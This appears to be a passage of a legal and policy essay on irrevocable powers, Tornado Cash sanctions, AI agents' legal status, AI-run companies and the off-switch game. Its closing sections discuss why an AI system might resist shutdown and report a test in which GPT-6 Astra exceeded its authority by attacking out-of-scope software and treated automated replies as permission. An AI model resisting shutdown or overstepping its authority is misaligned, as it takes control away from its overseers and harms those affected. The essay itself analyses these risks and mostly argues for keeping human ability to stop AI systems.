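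Willett also observed that the pools kept running despite the sanctions, so North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. This supports his conclusion less well, because sanctions are orders to people, and these were effective enough against six law-abiding users that they sued to have them lifted.

The DAO provides a better objection to the ruling. Ethereum's community reversed a theft in 2016, so it could presumably agree to disable the pools, which means they are not quite beyond human control. But thousands of strangers do not own everything recorded on a ledger merely because they might agree to change it, just as voters do not own every house that a legislature could take by statute. Willett's conclusion still holds, although "nobody has the right or the means to stop it alone" would be more accurate than "nobody can stop it".

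The decision leaves a gap in sanctions law, which Willett acknowledged and said only Congress could fill. It also gives developers a reason to give up their keys, since the pools would have been easier to sanction had the developers kept control. The gap may be fairly small, though. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many similar organisations retain some control over their networks, and the reasoning would not seem to protect them. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, and the Lazarus Group was already on the list.

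### The end of the sanctions

The Treasury did not appeal, according to the law firm Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Treasury's *Notice* (2025) told the district court that Tornado Cash had been taken off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. This went further than the ruling required, because it lifted sanctions on the website and the changeable contracts as well as the pools. Steptoe quotes the official reason, which referred to "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the listing had been unlawful.

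The Treasury then argued that the case was over because the users had everything they could ask for. The users replied within days that OFAC could not avoid a judgment this way, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* by the law firm Paul Hastings. They had reason to want a judgment, since an agency that removes a name voluntarily can put it back. The district court ruled in their favor in April 2025.

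Semenov stayed on the sanctions list. The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for this kind of software, noted this in *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, an announcement that otherwise welcomed the change. His position shows how little the ruling did for the developers personally, since the Treasury can still block the property of a man who helped to write the program, even though it cannot block the program itself because nobody owns it.

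### The developers' criminal cases

In May 2024, six months before the Fifth Circuit's decision, a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He had argued that users were responsible for how they used the service. According to The Hacker News' *Dutch Court Sentences Tornado Cash Co-Founder to 5 Years in Prison* (2024), the court said the founders were entirely responsible for the service's operations and had built it without adequate safeguards against abuse. Pertsev appealed within days (CoinDesk, *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict*, 2024).

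The Dutch decision and *Van Loon* can be reconciled, because Willett asked whether anybody owned the pools in 2022, while the Dutch court asked what Pertsev had done in creating and running the service. Someone who starts a machine that he knows he cannot stop may be responsible for starting it. On this view, the lack of an off switch is no defence and may count against him, because his only chance to prevent the harm was before he started the machine.

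It is hard to say where that responsibility ends, since people misuse many useful programs. Storm's prosecution in New York has depended partly on this question. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiracy to launder money and to evade sanctions. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. He said it was not. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

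Prosecutors say that Storm kept updating the service and collected millions of dollars in fees while he knew that sanctioned hackers were using it. His lawyers answer that maintaining a lawful service does not make him an accomplice to its users' crimes, as Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports. If the prosecutors are right about the facts, the immutability of the pools does little to help him, because he could have stopped working on the parts around them even though he couldn't switch off the pools themselves. The prosecutors asked for a retrial on the two undecided charges to be held from 5 to 12 October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, while Storm was asking Failla to acquit him on all three charges.

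### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

The European Union, by contrast, requires one class of smart contracts to include a way to stop them. Article 36 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers businesses that sell applications using smart contracts to carry out data-sharing agreements. If there is no such seller, it covers anyone who deploys the contracts for others as part of a trade or profession. *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the main requirements as access controls, records of the code and transactions, consistency with the underlying agreement, and a mechanism for safe termination or interruption.

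For example, a tractor manufacturer might use a smart contract to send a farmer's soil data to an insurer every night for a fee. If a fault made the program also send the data to the insurer's competitors, someone would have to be able to stop it. An immutable contract could not meet this requirement. But article 36 would not have applied to The DAO, which pooled money for investment, or to Tornado Cash's pools, because neither carried out an agreement to share data.

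A stop function need not let either side escape its bargain. According to the Act's preamble, the requirement implies the consent of both parties to the data-sharing agreement. The farmer could not switch off the program alone just because he had found a better price, but he and the insurer could stop it together. This keeps the commitment largely believable and still lets people correct a mistake. It works less well if one party benefits from the fault and refuses to agree. If the insurer refused, the farmer would need a court or an independent person with a key. Anyone who has a key can lose it, misuse it or have it stolen, which is why some developers prefer not to have one.

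Article 36 may be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would delete the rules on smart contracts. The package went jointly to two committees of the European Parliament, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A third, the legal affairs committee, still discussed the deletion as a proposal in a draft opinion of June 2026 (European Parliament (2026)). In July the member states' governments were still negotiating their own version, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, so the repeal had not become law. If it does, businesses can still build in a way to stop their smart contracts, but article 36 will no longer require it.

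## Whether an AI system can hold an irrevocable power

Under current American and English law, an AI system cannot hold a power given as security, because it cannot own property, be owed a debt or pay damages for its mistakes. But a lender can hold the power and let an AI agent decide when to use it. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks for someone, and the name does not make it an agent in law.) The borrower cannot revoke the power, but the lender can switch off the AI agent at any time. Lawyers have suggested arrangements that would make software's control harder to remove. Of these, a company run by software comes closest to an AI system holding the power itself.

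### The legal status of AI agents

A comment in the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of its user that can be neither a principal nor an agent. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had failed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, treats contracts similarly. A program can make a contract without any human reviewing it, but the contract binds the person who uses the program.

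*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) applies the same view to current AI agents. Agency depends on consent, and software cannot consent to work for anyone. The law also disciplines human agents with penalties that have no effect on software. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50 himself, which an AI agent could not do because it has no money of its own.

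Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that an AI agent answers to too many parties. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third builds the product, and the user gives the agent a task. The user cannot see most of the instructions that shape the agent's behaviour, so he cannot count on its loyalty. The agent may also fail to follow lawful instructions, or follow unlawful ones.

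These are good reasons not to treat an AI system as an agent, but they do not show that it cannot hold a power given as security. A lender who holds such a power is not really an agent either, so a system too unreliable to be the borrower's broker might still hold a power to sell his property.

The main obstacles are ownership and responsibility. The power must protect a debt owed to someone or someone's title to property. Under the English Act of 1971, that person must be the holder of the power, and an AI system can neither be owed a debt nor own property. A borrower also needs someone to sue if the holder wrongly sells the borrower's property, and Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

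Scholars disagree about how much existing law and technology can do to control AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl reply that much of it already exists, since an AI agent can trade only through interfaces that other businesses control. For example, a stockbroker could let a lender's software sell from only one account and no more than 10,000 shares a day. The broker's system would reject any order outside those limits, whereas a human agent could disobey them and face the consequences later. This is useful protection, although it wouldn't prevent an unjustified sale within the limits.

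### Laws on AI personhood

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws to stop judges from ever recognising AI systems as legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. It became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026 (*HB 849*, FastDemocracy bill tracker, 2025).

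Other states have considered similar bills to deny AI systems personhood. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Frontiers describes recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

The enacted laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. But they would make it harder for a judge to recognize a very capable system as the holder of a power.

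An AI Frontiers article argues that these laws are premature. It cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. On this view, the law could fix the lack of assets that Cheong and colleagues identify, since a system with its own money and goals would have something to lose. The article concedes that nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would influence an AI system's behaviour. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood altogether, calling it "both unjustified and disastrous".

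Giving a system assets would not be enough to protect a borrower. If a system with $20,000 wrongly sold a borrower's shares worth $1 million, he would recover at most $20,000 from it, and its legal personality might prevent him from suing the people who set it up.

### The pledged shares

Suppose a borrower pledges his 10,000 shares in a listed company, which trade at $100 each, as security for a $600,000 loan. The agreement lets the lender sell the shares if their total value falls below $750,000, or $75 a share. The lender, a finance company, gives an AI agent access to its stockbroker so that the agent can watch the price and order the sale.

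When the price reaches $76, the borrower writes to revoke the authority of "the lender and its software". The letter has no effect, because the power secures his debt. The next day the price falls to $74, and the AI agent sells 8,220 shares at an average of $73. This raises just over $600,000, which repays the loan if we ignore interest and costs, and the borrower gets the other 1,780 shares back. American law usually requires a lender to warn the borrower before selling his property, but not when the property trades on a recognised market, so the AI agent can sell within seconds.

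If the lender had expected the price to recover, it could have prevented the sale by lowering the threshold to $70, telling the AI agent to wait, or switching it off and giving the job to an employee. Unlike a dismissed broker, the AI agent could not claim damages, because it has no contract with the lender and no commission to lose.

| Event | Lender's power to sell | AI agent's access |
|---|---|---|
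| Borrower tries to revoke | Continues | Continues if the lender wishes |
| Lender switches the AI agent off | Continues | Ends |
| Software supplier withdraws the product | Continues | Ends |
| Lender sells the loan to a bank | Passes to the bank | Continues only if the bank wants it |
| Borrower repays | Ends | Lender must end it |

The irrevocable power therefore belongs to the lender, which uses the AI agent to exercise it and can replace that agent. The lender might have promised the borrower that only the AI agent would decide when to sell, perhaps because the borrower did not trust the lender's employees. The lender could still switch the AI agent off, although it might then owe the borrower damages. In the terms used for ordinary agents, the lender would have the power, but no longer the right, to stop the AI agent.

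### Who answers for a wrongful sale

Suppose instead that the company splits its stock, giving shareholders two shares for each one they held. The borrower now has 20,000 shares at $50, still worth $1 million. The AI agent multiplies the new price by the old number of shares, calculates a value of $500,000 and sells 10,000 shares at an average of $49.

The lender is liable because the borrower had not defaulted, so the lender had no right to sell, and an honest mistake about that is no defence. The sale reduced the borrower's debt by $490,000. If replacing the shares costs him $580,000 by the time he finds out, he has lost $90,000, though courts have several ways of choosing the date and price for this calculation. He can probably deduct the loss from the $110,000 he still owes, but he probably cannot recover the shares, because an innocent buyer on a stock exchange normally keeps them.

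The lender might say that the AI agent made its own decision. Air Canada tried a similar argument after its website's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but any other result would let a business avoid liability by replacing its staff with software.

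Cheong and colleagues doubt that the rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongs suits AI agents. Courts applying it may ask, for instance, whether an employee acted for personal reasons, which is hard to ask about software. But the borrower doesn't need that rule, because the lender itself owed him a duty not to sell before he defaulted. His claim would be the same if an impostor had tricked the AI agent. This danger is realistic because Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which someone gained administrator access to an AI agent just by using a false display name.

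The lender can try to recover its loss from whoever made the mistake. That may be difficult, because the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, with the one that built the product, or in the lender's own instructions. Software suppliers' terms also commonly disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. The borrower doesn't have to resolve these problems before he can claim.

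### A power held for the lender's benefit

In many American states, a trustee with no stake in the debt holds the lender's power of sale. So a borrower might try to appoint an AI system in the trustee's place, with the words "I irrevocably authorise this system to sell my shares for the lender's benefit."

This removes the objection that nobody can owe the system a debt, but the system still lacks the legal capacity to hold the power. The borrower can also sue a trustee who sells too cheaply, but not the system, because it has no legal duties.

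A court would probably try to uphold the bargain by treating the lender as the holder and the system as its tool. The lender could then stop the system, as in the pledged-shares example. If the court took the words literally, nobody would hold the power, and the lender would have to rely on any other security it held. The risk is greater for a voting proxy, because Delaware judges resolve ambiguities in favour of the shareholder and, under the rule in *Zohar II*, require the interest to belong to the proxy holder.

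A bank could instead hold the power and promise to sell only when the system recommends it. This arrangement would work for a power of sale in most American states, but it would put the bank in control. The bank could refuse to act on an obvious error, the lender could agree to release the power, and the borrower could ask a court to stop a wrongful sale.

### A trust whose trustee must follow the system

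An irrevocable trust takes property away from its owner, so it is more like the mortgage Hunt refused than the power he accepted. Suppose a woman transfers shares worth $5 million to a trustee for her two adult children. She gives up any right to revoke the trust and requires the trustee to buy and sell whatever an AI system recommends. If she later dislikes the system's choices, she cannot dismiss it or take the shares back.

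American law already allows a trust in which the trustee must follow someone else's investment instructions. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted, the person who gives those instructions is a "trust director". An AI system cannot be a trust director, because a director has to be a legal person. But the trust's terms could require the trustee to act when the system makes a recommendation, much as another trust might require a sale when a share index falls by 20 per cent.

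The trustee still owns the shares and has to place each order. Suppose the system recommends putting the whole $5 million into one small company. The trustee can ask a court whether to comply. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court can change a trust's terms when circumstances its creator did not anticipate would otherwise frustrate its purposes. A court can also replace the trustee. The trust cannot exclude these powers or the trustee's duty to act in good faith.

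The children may be able to end the trust without the trustee's help. In England, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end a trust, even if its creator objects. Most American states protect the creator's purposes more strongly, but often let the creator change or end the trust if all the beneficiaries agree. The woman's transfer is irrevocable in the sense that she cannot undo it alone, but it does not give the system permanent control.

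A system that trades every few seconds could lose most of the money before a court hears an application. If the trustee connects the system directly to a stockbroker, the trustee keeps the right to withhold an order but has no practical way to use it.

### Bayern's company without members

A company can own property, lend money and hold a power given as security. If software runs the company, the borrower still cannot revoke the power, and there may be no human lender to switch the software off.

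Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how to create such a company in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). A founder forms a limited liability company, whose owners are called members, and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program determines. The founder then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The program controls the company, which is a legal person, but does not become a legal person itself.

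Under the uniform statute that many states follow, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could exclude this rule because the statute did not list it among the rules the founder must keep. Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's theory in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought such companies were possible and was alarmed by them. He expected criminals to find these companies useful and doubted that states competing to attract new companies would act against them.

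Bayern's argument depends heavily on an omission in the statute. Legislators who let business partners write their own rules probably did not mean to allow a company with no partners, and a judge would have good reason to read the statute as not allowing one. Delaware's statute is also less favorable to the argument, because a company there generally dissolves unless someone replaces the last member.

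If the scheme worked, nobody inside the company could overrule the program. Outsiders could still intervene, but only for particular reasons. The state could dissolve the company if it failed to pay fees or file reports, a creditor with an unpaid judgment could have the company's property seized, and a borrower could ask a court to forbid a wrongful sale. Carrying out the court's order might require the help of a stockbroker, a bank or the business whose computers ran the program. None of these outsiders could replace the program merely because it was making poor decisions, as an owner normally could.

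The laws against AI personhood may not prevent an AI system from holding an irrevocable power because, as AI Frontiers notes, they do not address whether a non-person can run a company. A ban on AI systems holding corporate office, like those proposed in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, would come closer to preventing it.

### Delaware's AI companies

Delaware may allow a more cautious version. In July 2026, John Nay, the chief executive of the software firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, announced a plan for companies run by AI agents. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that Nay had argued three years earlier that some states' laws did not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. But GovTech reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had told the state's AI commission that an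 AI agent probably could not form a limited liability company under existing rules, because they require "human touches."

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. Unlike Bayern's company, it would have an owner, its sole member. The bill would count the AI agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. It would also presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the consequences that a careful human would have foreseen. These presumptions would help an injured person prove a claim without having to show what the agent knew or intended.

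Each company would operate in a supervised trial for up to 24 months and deal only with other businesses. The applicant, who would become the company's owner, would have to swear that it could shut the AI agent down. The official in charge could also order the company dissolved immediately, on grounds such as breaking the law or acting against the public interest. The owner could appeal to a committee that includes the Chief Justice and the Attorney General, but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court.

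Most of the criticism concerns money. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the owner would be liable for the company's debts only if it left the company with too little capital or used it for fraud or other illegal purposes. David Hoffman, a law professor, worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has answered that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. WHYY expected legislators to consider the bill in January 2027.

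Claudio Zucca makes the objection more precise in an abstract reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026). Companies run by software cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many companies with little capital each. These companies may also all use the same model and make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose a hundred of them each make one loan and misread the same stock split, costing each borrower $90,000. If each company has $50,000 left after paying its own secured lenders, the borrowers are owed $9 million and recover $5 million. A minimum capital requirement for each company solves this only if the state sets it high enough to cover a failure that affects them all.

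Shutting down the AI agent would not release a borrower from a valid power. Suppose an AI company made a loan to another business, secured by the borrower's shares, and the state dissolved the company halfway through the loan. The loan would still be an asset of the company, and whoever wound up its affairs could collect the debt or sell the loan to a bank. The bank could then sell the shares if the borrower defaulted, with or without software.

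## Whether giving up the power to stop an AI system could be justified

A lender with an irrevocable power of sale can still choose not to sell, and can switch off any software that makes the sale for it. Giving an AI system authority that nobody can withdraw is a much bigger step, because nobody could then stop the system from acting. It could make sense if the people able to stop the system would use that power badly and could not restrain themselves, or if promising never to stop it brought more benefit than keeping the power to do so. In most such cases, though, giving the authority to a person, imposing a delay or requiring someone else's consent would bring much the same benefit and leave a way to correct mistakes.

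### The off-switch game

An AI system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give an AI system a reason to leave its off switch working.

In their game, the AI system moves first. It can act without consulting its principal, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the principal to either allow it or switch the system off. The action is worth U to the principal, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The principal knows U. The system wants whatever is best for him but has only an estimate of U.

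Suppose the principal judges perfectly, so he allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If the system waits, he gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. If it acts at once he gets both, and if it switches itself off he gets neither. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the system thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

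- the average benefit that the system would lose by switching itself off, which is the probability that U is positive times its average size when it is;
- the average harm that it would do by acting at once, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information cannot make a decision worse. The system learns from the principal's choice whether the action is good. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the system would learn nothing from it and gain nothing by waiting.

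The argument also applies to a principal who is deciding whether to keep the switch, because in the game he and the system have the same objective. If the system has a different objective, he has even more reason to keep the switch, but the system may have a reason to disable it.

### What the switch is worth

Suppose a company's AI agent orders stock for its warehouse. Each order has a 0.8 probability of gaining $10,000 and a 0.2 probability of losing $30,000. In thousands of dollars, an order that nobody can stop is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If a manager reviews each order and never makes a mistake, he stops the bad ones, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The power to stop an order is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

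Now suppose the manager errs with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. An order is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

| Chance of error (e) | Value with the switch | What a promise never to use it must earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | More than 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | More than 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | More than 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | More than 1.8 |
| 0.43 | 2.0 | Anything at all |
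| 0.5 | 1.0 | Nothing |

The manager does better without the switch if he is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, or if the promise earns more than 6 − 14e, where e is his error rate. If he decided by tossing a coin, an order would be worth 1 with the switch and 2 without it.

But a manager who knows that his judgement is this bad can leave the switch alone, and an order is then worth 2. He gains by giving up the switch only if he expects that he would otherwise use it against his better judgement. A patient who writes a psychiatric self-binding directive is in that position, but most managers are not.

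### Different kinds of mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any pattern of human error. The pattern matters because stopping a good order and failing to stop a bad one do different amounts of harm.

A manager who never stops an order does no harm, since the result is the same as having no switch. One who stops every order reduces the value to zero. If the manager stops only half the bad orders, which saves 3, and wrongly stops a tenth of the good ones, which loses 0.8, the switch still adds 2.2.

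The value of the switch also depends on how reliable the AI agent is. If only one order in a hundred were bad, the switch would be worth having only if the manager erred less than about 3 per cent of the time. If that one bad order lost $600,000 instead of $30,000, the switch would be worth having even if he erred up to about 38 per cent of the time. A fallible supervisor can therefore do more harm than good when the work is routine and the agent is very reliable, but even a fairly poor supervisor is worth having if the agent might occasionally do something disastrous.

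Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. That is a good reason to keep the switch away from the toddler, but not from her parents or the company that runs the car.

### When the AI system knows more than the principal

The original game also assumes that the principal knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational principal may do better if the system sometimes acts without asking.

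In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether his computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth +2. The overall average is then 1, but it rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

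The assistant would do better still by telling the user which code it has. He would then allow only the matching code, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues show that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that receives the information can safely make the decision alone. Partial measures have less predictable effects. Giving the user more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make it best for the system to ask less often.

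This is a good argument for letting an AI agent do some things without asking first, as principals do with human agents every day, but a poor one for making that permission irrevocable. The user can still remove the assistant tomorrow if it damages his computer today, and a game about a single action leaves out the value of being able to do so.

Both versions of the game also assume that asking is free. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main result depends on this assumption. If reviewing each order cost the warehouse manager more than $6,000, he would do better to let the orders through unread, even if he never made a mistake. But keeping a switch in reserve costs much less than reviewing every order.

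### Coercion and declining judgement

A principal might want to give up his power over an AI agent because somebody could force him to use it. Suppose a retired man has an AI agent that invests his $2 million in savings and pays his bills. He worries that a robber will make him order it to transfer the money. If the agent would ignore the order, and robbers know this, they have no reason to threaten him. The secret ballot protects voters from coercion in a similar way.

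But the robber wants the money transferred, so the man could give up the power to redirect it and keep the power to stop all payments. He could also require three days' notice for any large transfer, or the consent of his daughter in another city. The robber would then have to hold him for three days or reach both of them. Banks use time locks on safes for this reason, and the staff can still open the safe in the morning.

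Using the warehouse figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of coercion that would cause a loss of 100. A switch that works immediately is worth 8 − 10 = −2 if the principal otherwise judges perfectly, so he would do better with no switch, which is worth 2. Now suppose a delay defeats nine out of ten attempts at coercion but makes the switch too slow to stop a quarter of the bad actions. The missed actions reduce the switch's value by 1.5 and the remaining risk of coercion reduces it by 1, so the delayed switch is worth 5.5. These figures are invented, but in this example, comparing only an unprotected switch with no switch would miss the best option, the delayed switch.

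A woman who expects to develop dementia may worry instead that she will become a poor judge of her own interests and that swindlers or relatives will take advantage of her. She might prefer an AI agent that keeps following the instructions she gave while she was well. That could be a sensible arrangement, but her declining judgement is a reason to give the power to stop the agent to somebody with better judgement. She could choose that person through a durable power of attorney, and a court could remove him if he behaved badly.

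If her relatives are the people she distrusts most, she could give one of them authority to halt the AI agent's payments but not to make any. That relative could steal little but might halt the payments out of spite, so she might also let an independent professional restart them.

### People who rely on the promise

Other people may rely on an AI system continuing to run. Suppose a charity promises 1,000 farmers $500 each if less than 300 millimetres of rain falls in the growing season. An AI system reads the weather data and makes the payments. The farmers spend more on seed because they expect the money in a drought. When the drought comes, the charity could save $500,000 by stopping the system, so the farmers have good reason to want a promise that the charity cannot break.

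But the farmers only need a system that the charity can't stop alone, just as a lender only needs a power of sale that the borrower can't revoke alone. They would probably want somebody to be able to stop the system if a broken rain gauge made it pay out in a wet year, leaving nothing for the next drought. A trustee could have that power, or the charity could have it subject to the consent of the farmers' representative.

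Suppose the promise would earn 7 in the warehouse example. Giving up the switch entirely would then bring in 2 + 7 = 9, compared with 8 for keeping it. If an independent person who errs 10 per cent of the time held the switch instead, the principal would get 6.6 plus whatever the promise still earned. That total would exceed 9 if the promise earned more than 2.4, about a third of its full value. People relying on the promise would probably give more than that for it, because the independent person gains nothing by breaking it.

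This answer is weaker if they trust nobody to hold the switch. Like some users of immutable contracts, they may expect a government to pressure whoever holds it. Five institutions in different countries could share control of the switch, with any three able to stop the system. But a determined government might still persuade three of them, and in an emergency three might not agree in time. People who fear governments more than faulty software could reasonably prefer a system with no switch.

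Their preference does not decide whether the bargain is justified for anyone else. If the system harms people who took no part in the bargain, they have lost the protection of an off switch and received nothing in return.

### Automatic retaliation

A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by destroying its attacker, and an enemy who realises this may doubt that it would retaliate. A machine that retaliated automatically, and that nobody could stop, would remove the doubt. This is probably the purest case for irrevocability, because the threat is weaker if anyone can stop the machine.

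But an uncertain threat can still deter. If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 10 per cent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. A country can usually make the chance that high by protecting its weapons and giving several commanders authority to use them.

The machine could also retaliate by mistake. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year when people control retaliation, and that an automatic system would halve it. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the system must launch by mistake less than once in 200 years on average to be worth having. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing, because conditions would change long before 200 years passed.

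In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how Soviet leaders considered fully automatic retaliation but built a system, Perimeter, that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

A delay or an outsider's consent would work less well here than in the other cases, because the attack might destroy whoever was supposed to act. A human holder is the best alternative. Deterrence also works badly if both sides automate, since one false alarm could set off both machines. By comparison, Schelling's buyer and seller lost only a house sale when each committed to a price the other could not accept.

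### Promises made to AI systems

The AI system itself might need a believable promise. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if people can switch off or retrain an advanced AI system whenever they like, it may have a reason to act against them first. People who expect this also have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that both sides would have more to gain from trade than from conflict.

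*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger protection, which would give AI systems legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computing resources they need to exist. These rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count a system that can copy itself.

Suppose a developer suspects that an AI system's goals differ from the ones it was meant to have. The developer offers to preserve the system and spend $10 million on a project it favours if it reveals the difference. If the system expects the developer to delete it as soon as it answers, the offer gives it no reason to tell the truth.

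But the developer can make the offer believable without giving up the power to stop the system. It can pay the $10 million to a trustee before asking the question and deposit a copy of the system with an independent institution. It could then stop the system but would still have to pay, much as an owner can dismiss his broker but still owes him damages. Because AI systems have no legal personality, someone else would need authority to enforce the trust. Running the stored copy later would reverse the shutdown, whereas nobody could reverse a decision to give up control.

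A human holder could also protect the system from an unfair shutdown. A court might have to approve a permanent deletion, for instance, while the developer kept the power to order an immediate pause. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise suggests reconciling AI rights with safety through due process and the balancing of rights.

People could repeal a property right as easily as they could change the law to take the trust's money, so this risk is not a reason to prefer inalienable rights to the trust. Only a system with physical control of its own computers would be safe from a change in the law, and that system would no longer need anyone's promise.

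Inalienability would also make it harder for an AI system to make promises of its own. If it could never give up its computing resources, it could not pledge them to a lender, and people who dealt with it would have less reason to trust it. This weakens the argument from trade, because trade requires both sides to be able to make commitments.

*Against Coercion* considers the objection that a superintelligent system might accept such a contract only because the contract offered better prospects at first than living under human control. It replies that the system would have lasting reasons to keep the contract, including protection against other AI systems. If so, people would rarely need to stop the system. But if the reply is mistaken, they would find out after giving up their means of stopping it.

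### Whether AI agents stay within their authority

The 0.2 chance of a bad action in the warehouse example is an assumption. Nobody has a dependable figure for real AI agents, because the chance varies greatly with the task, the instructions and the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. In simulations of security work, Astra completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

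Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule requiring a third party's consent therefore needs a person to consider the request.

These results do not show how often Astra exceeds its authority in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

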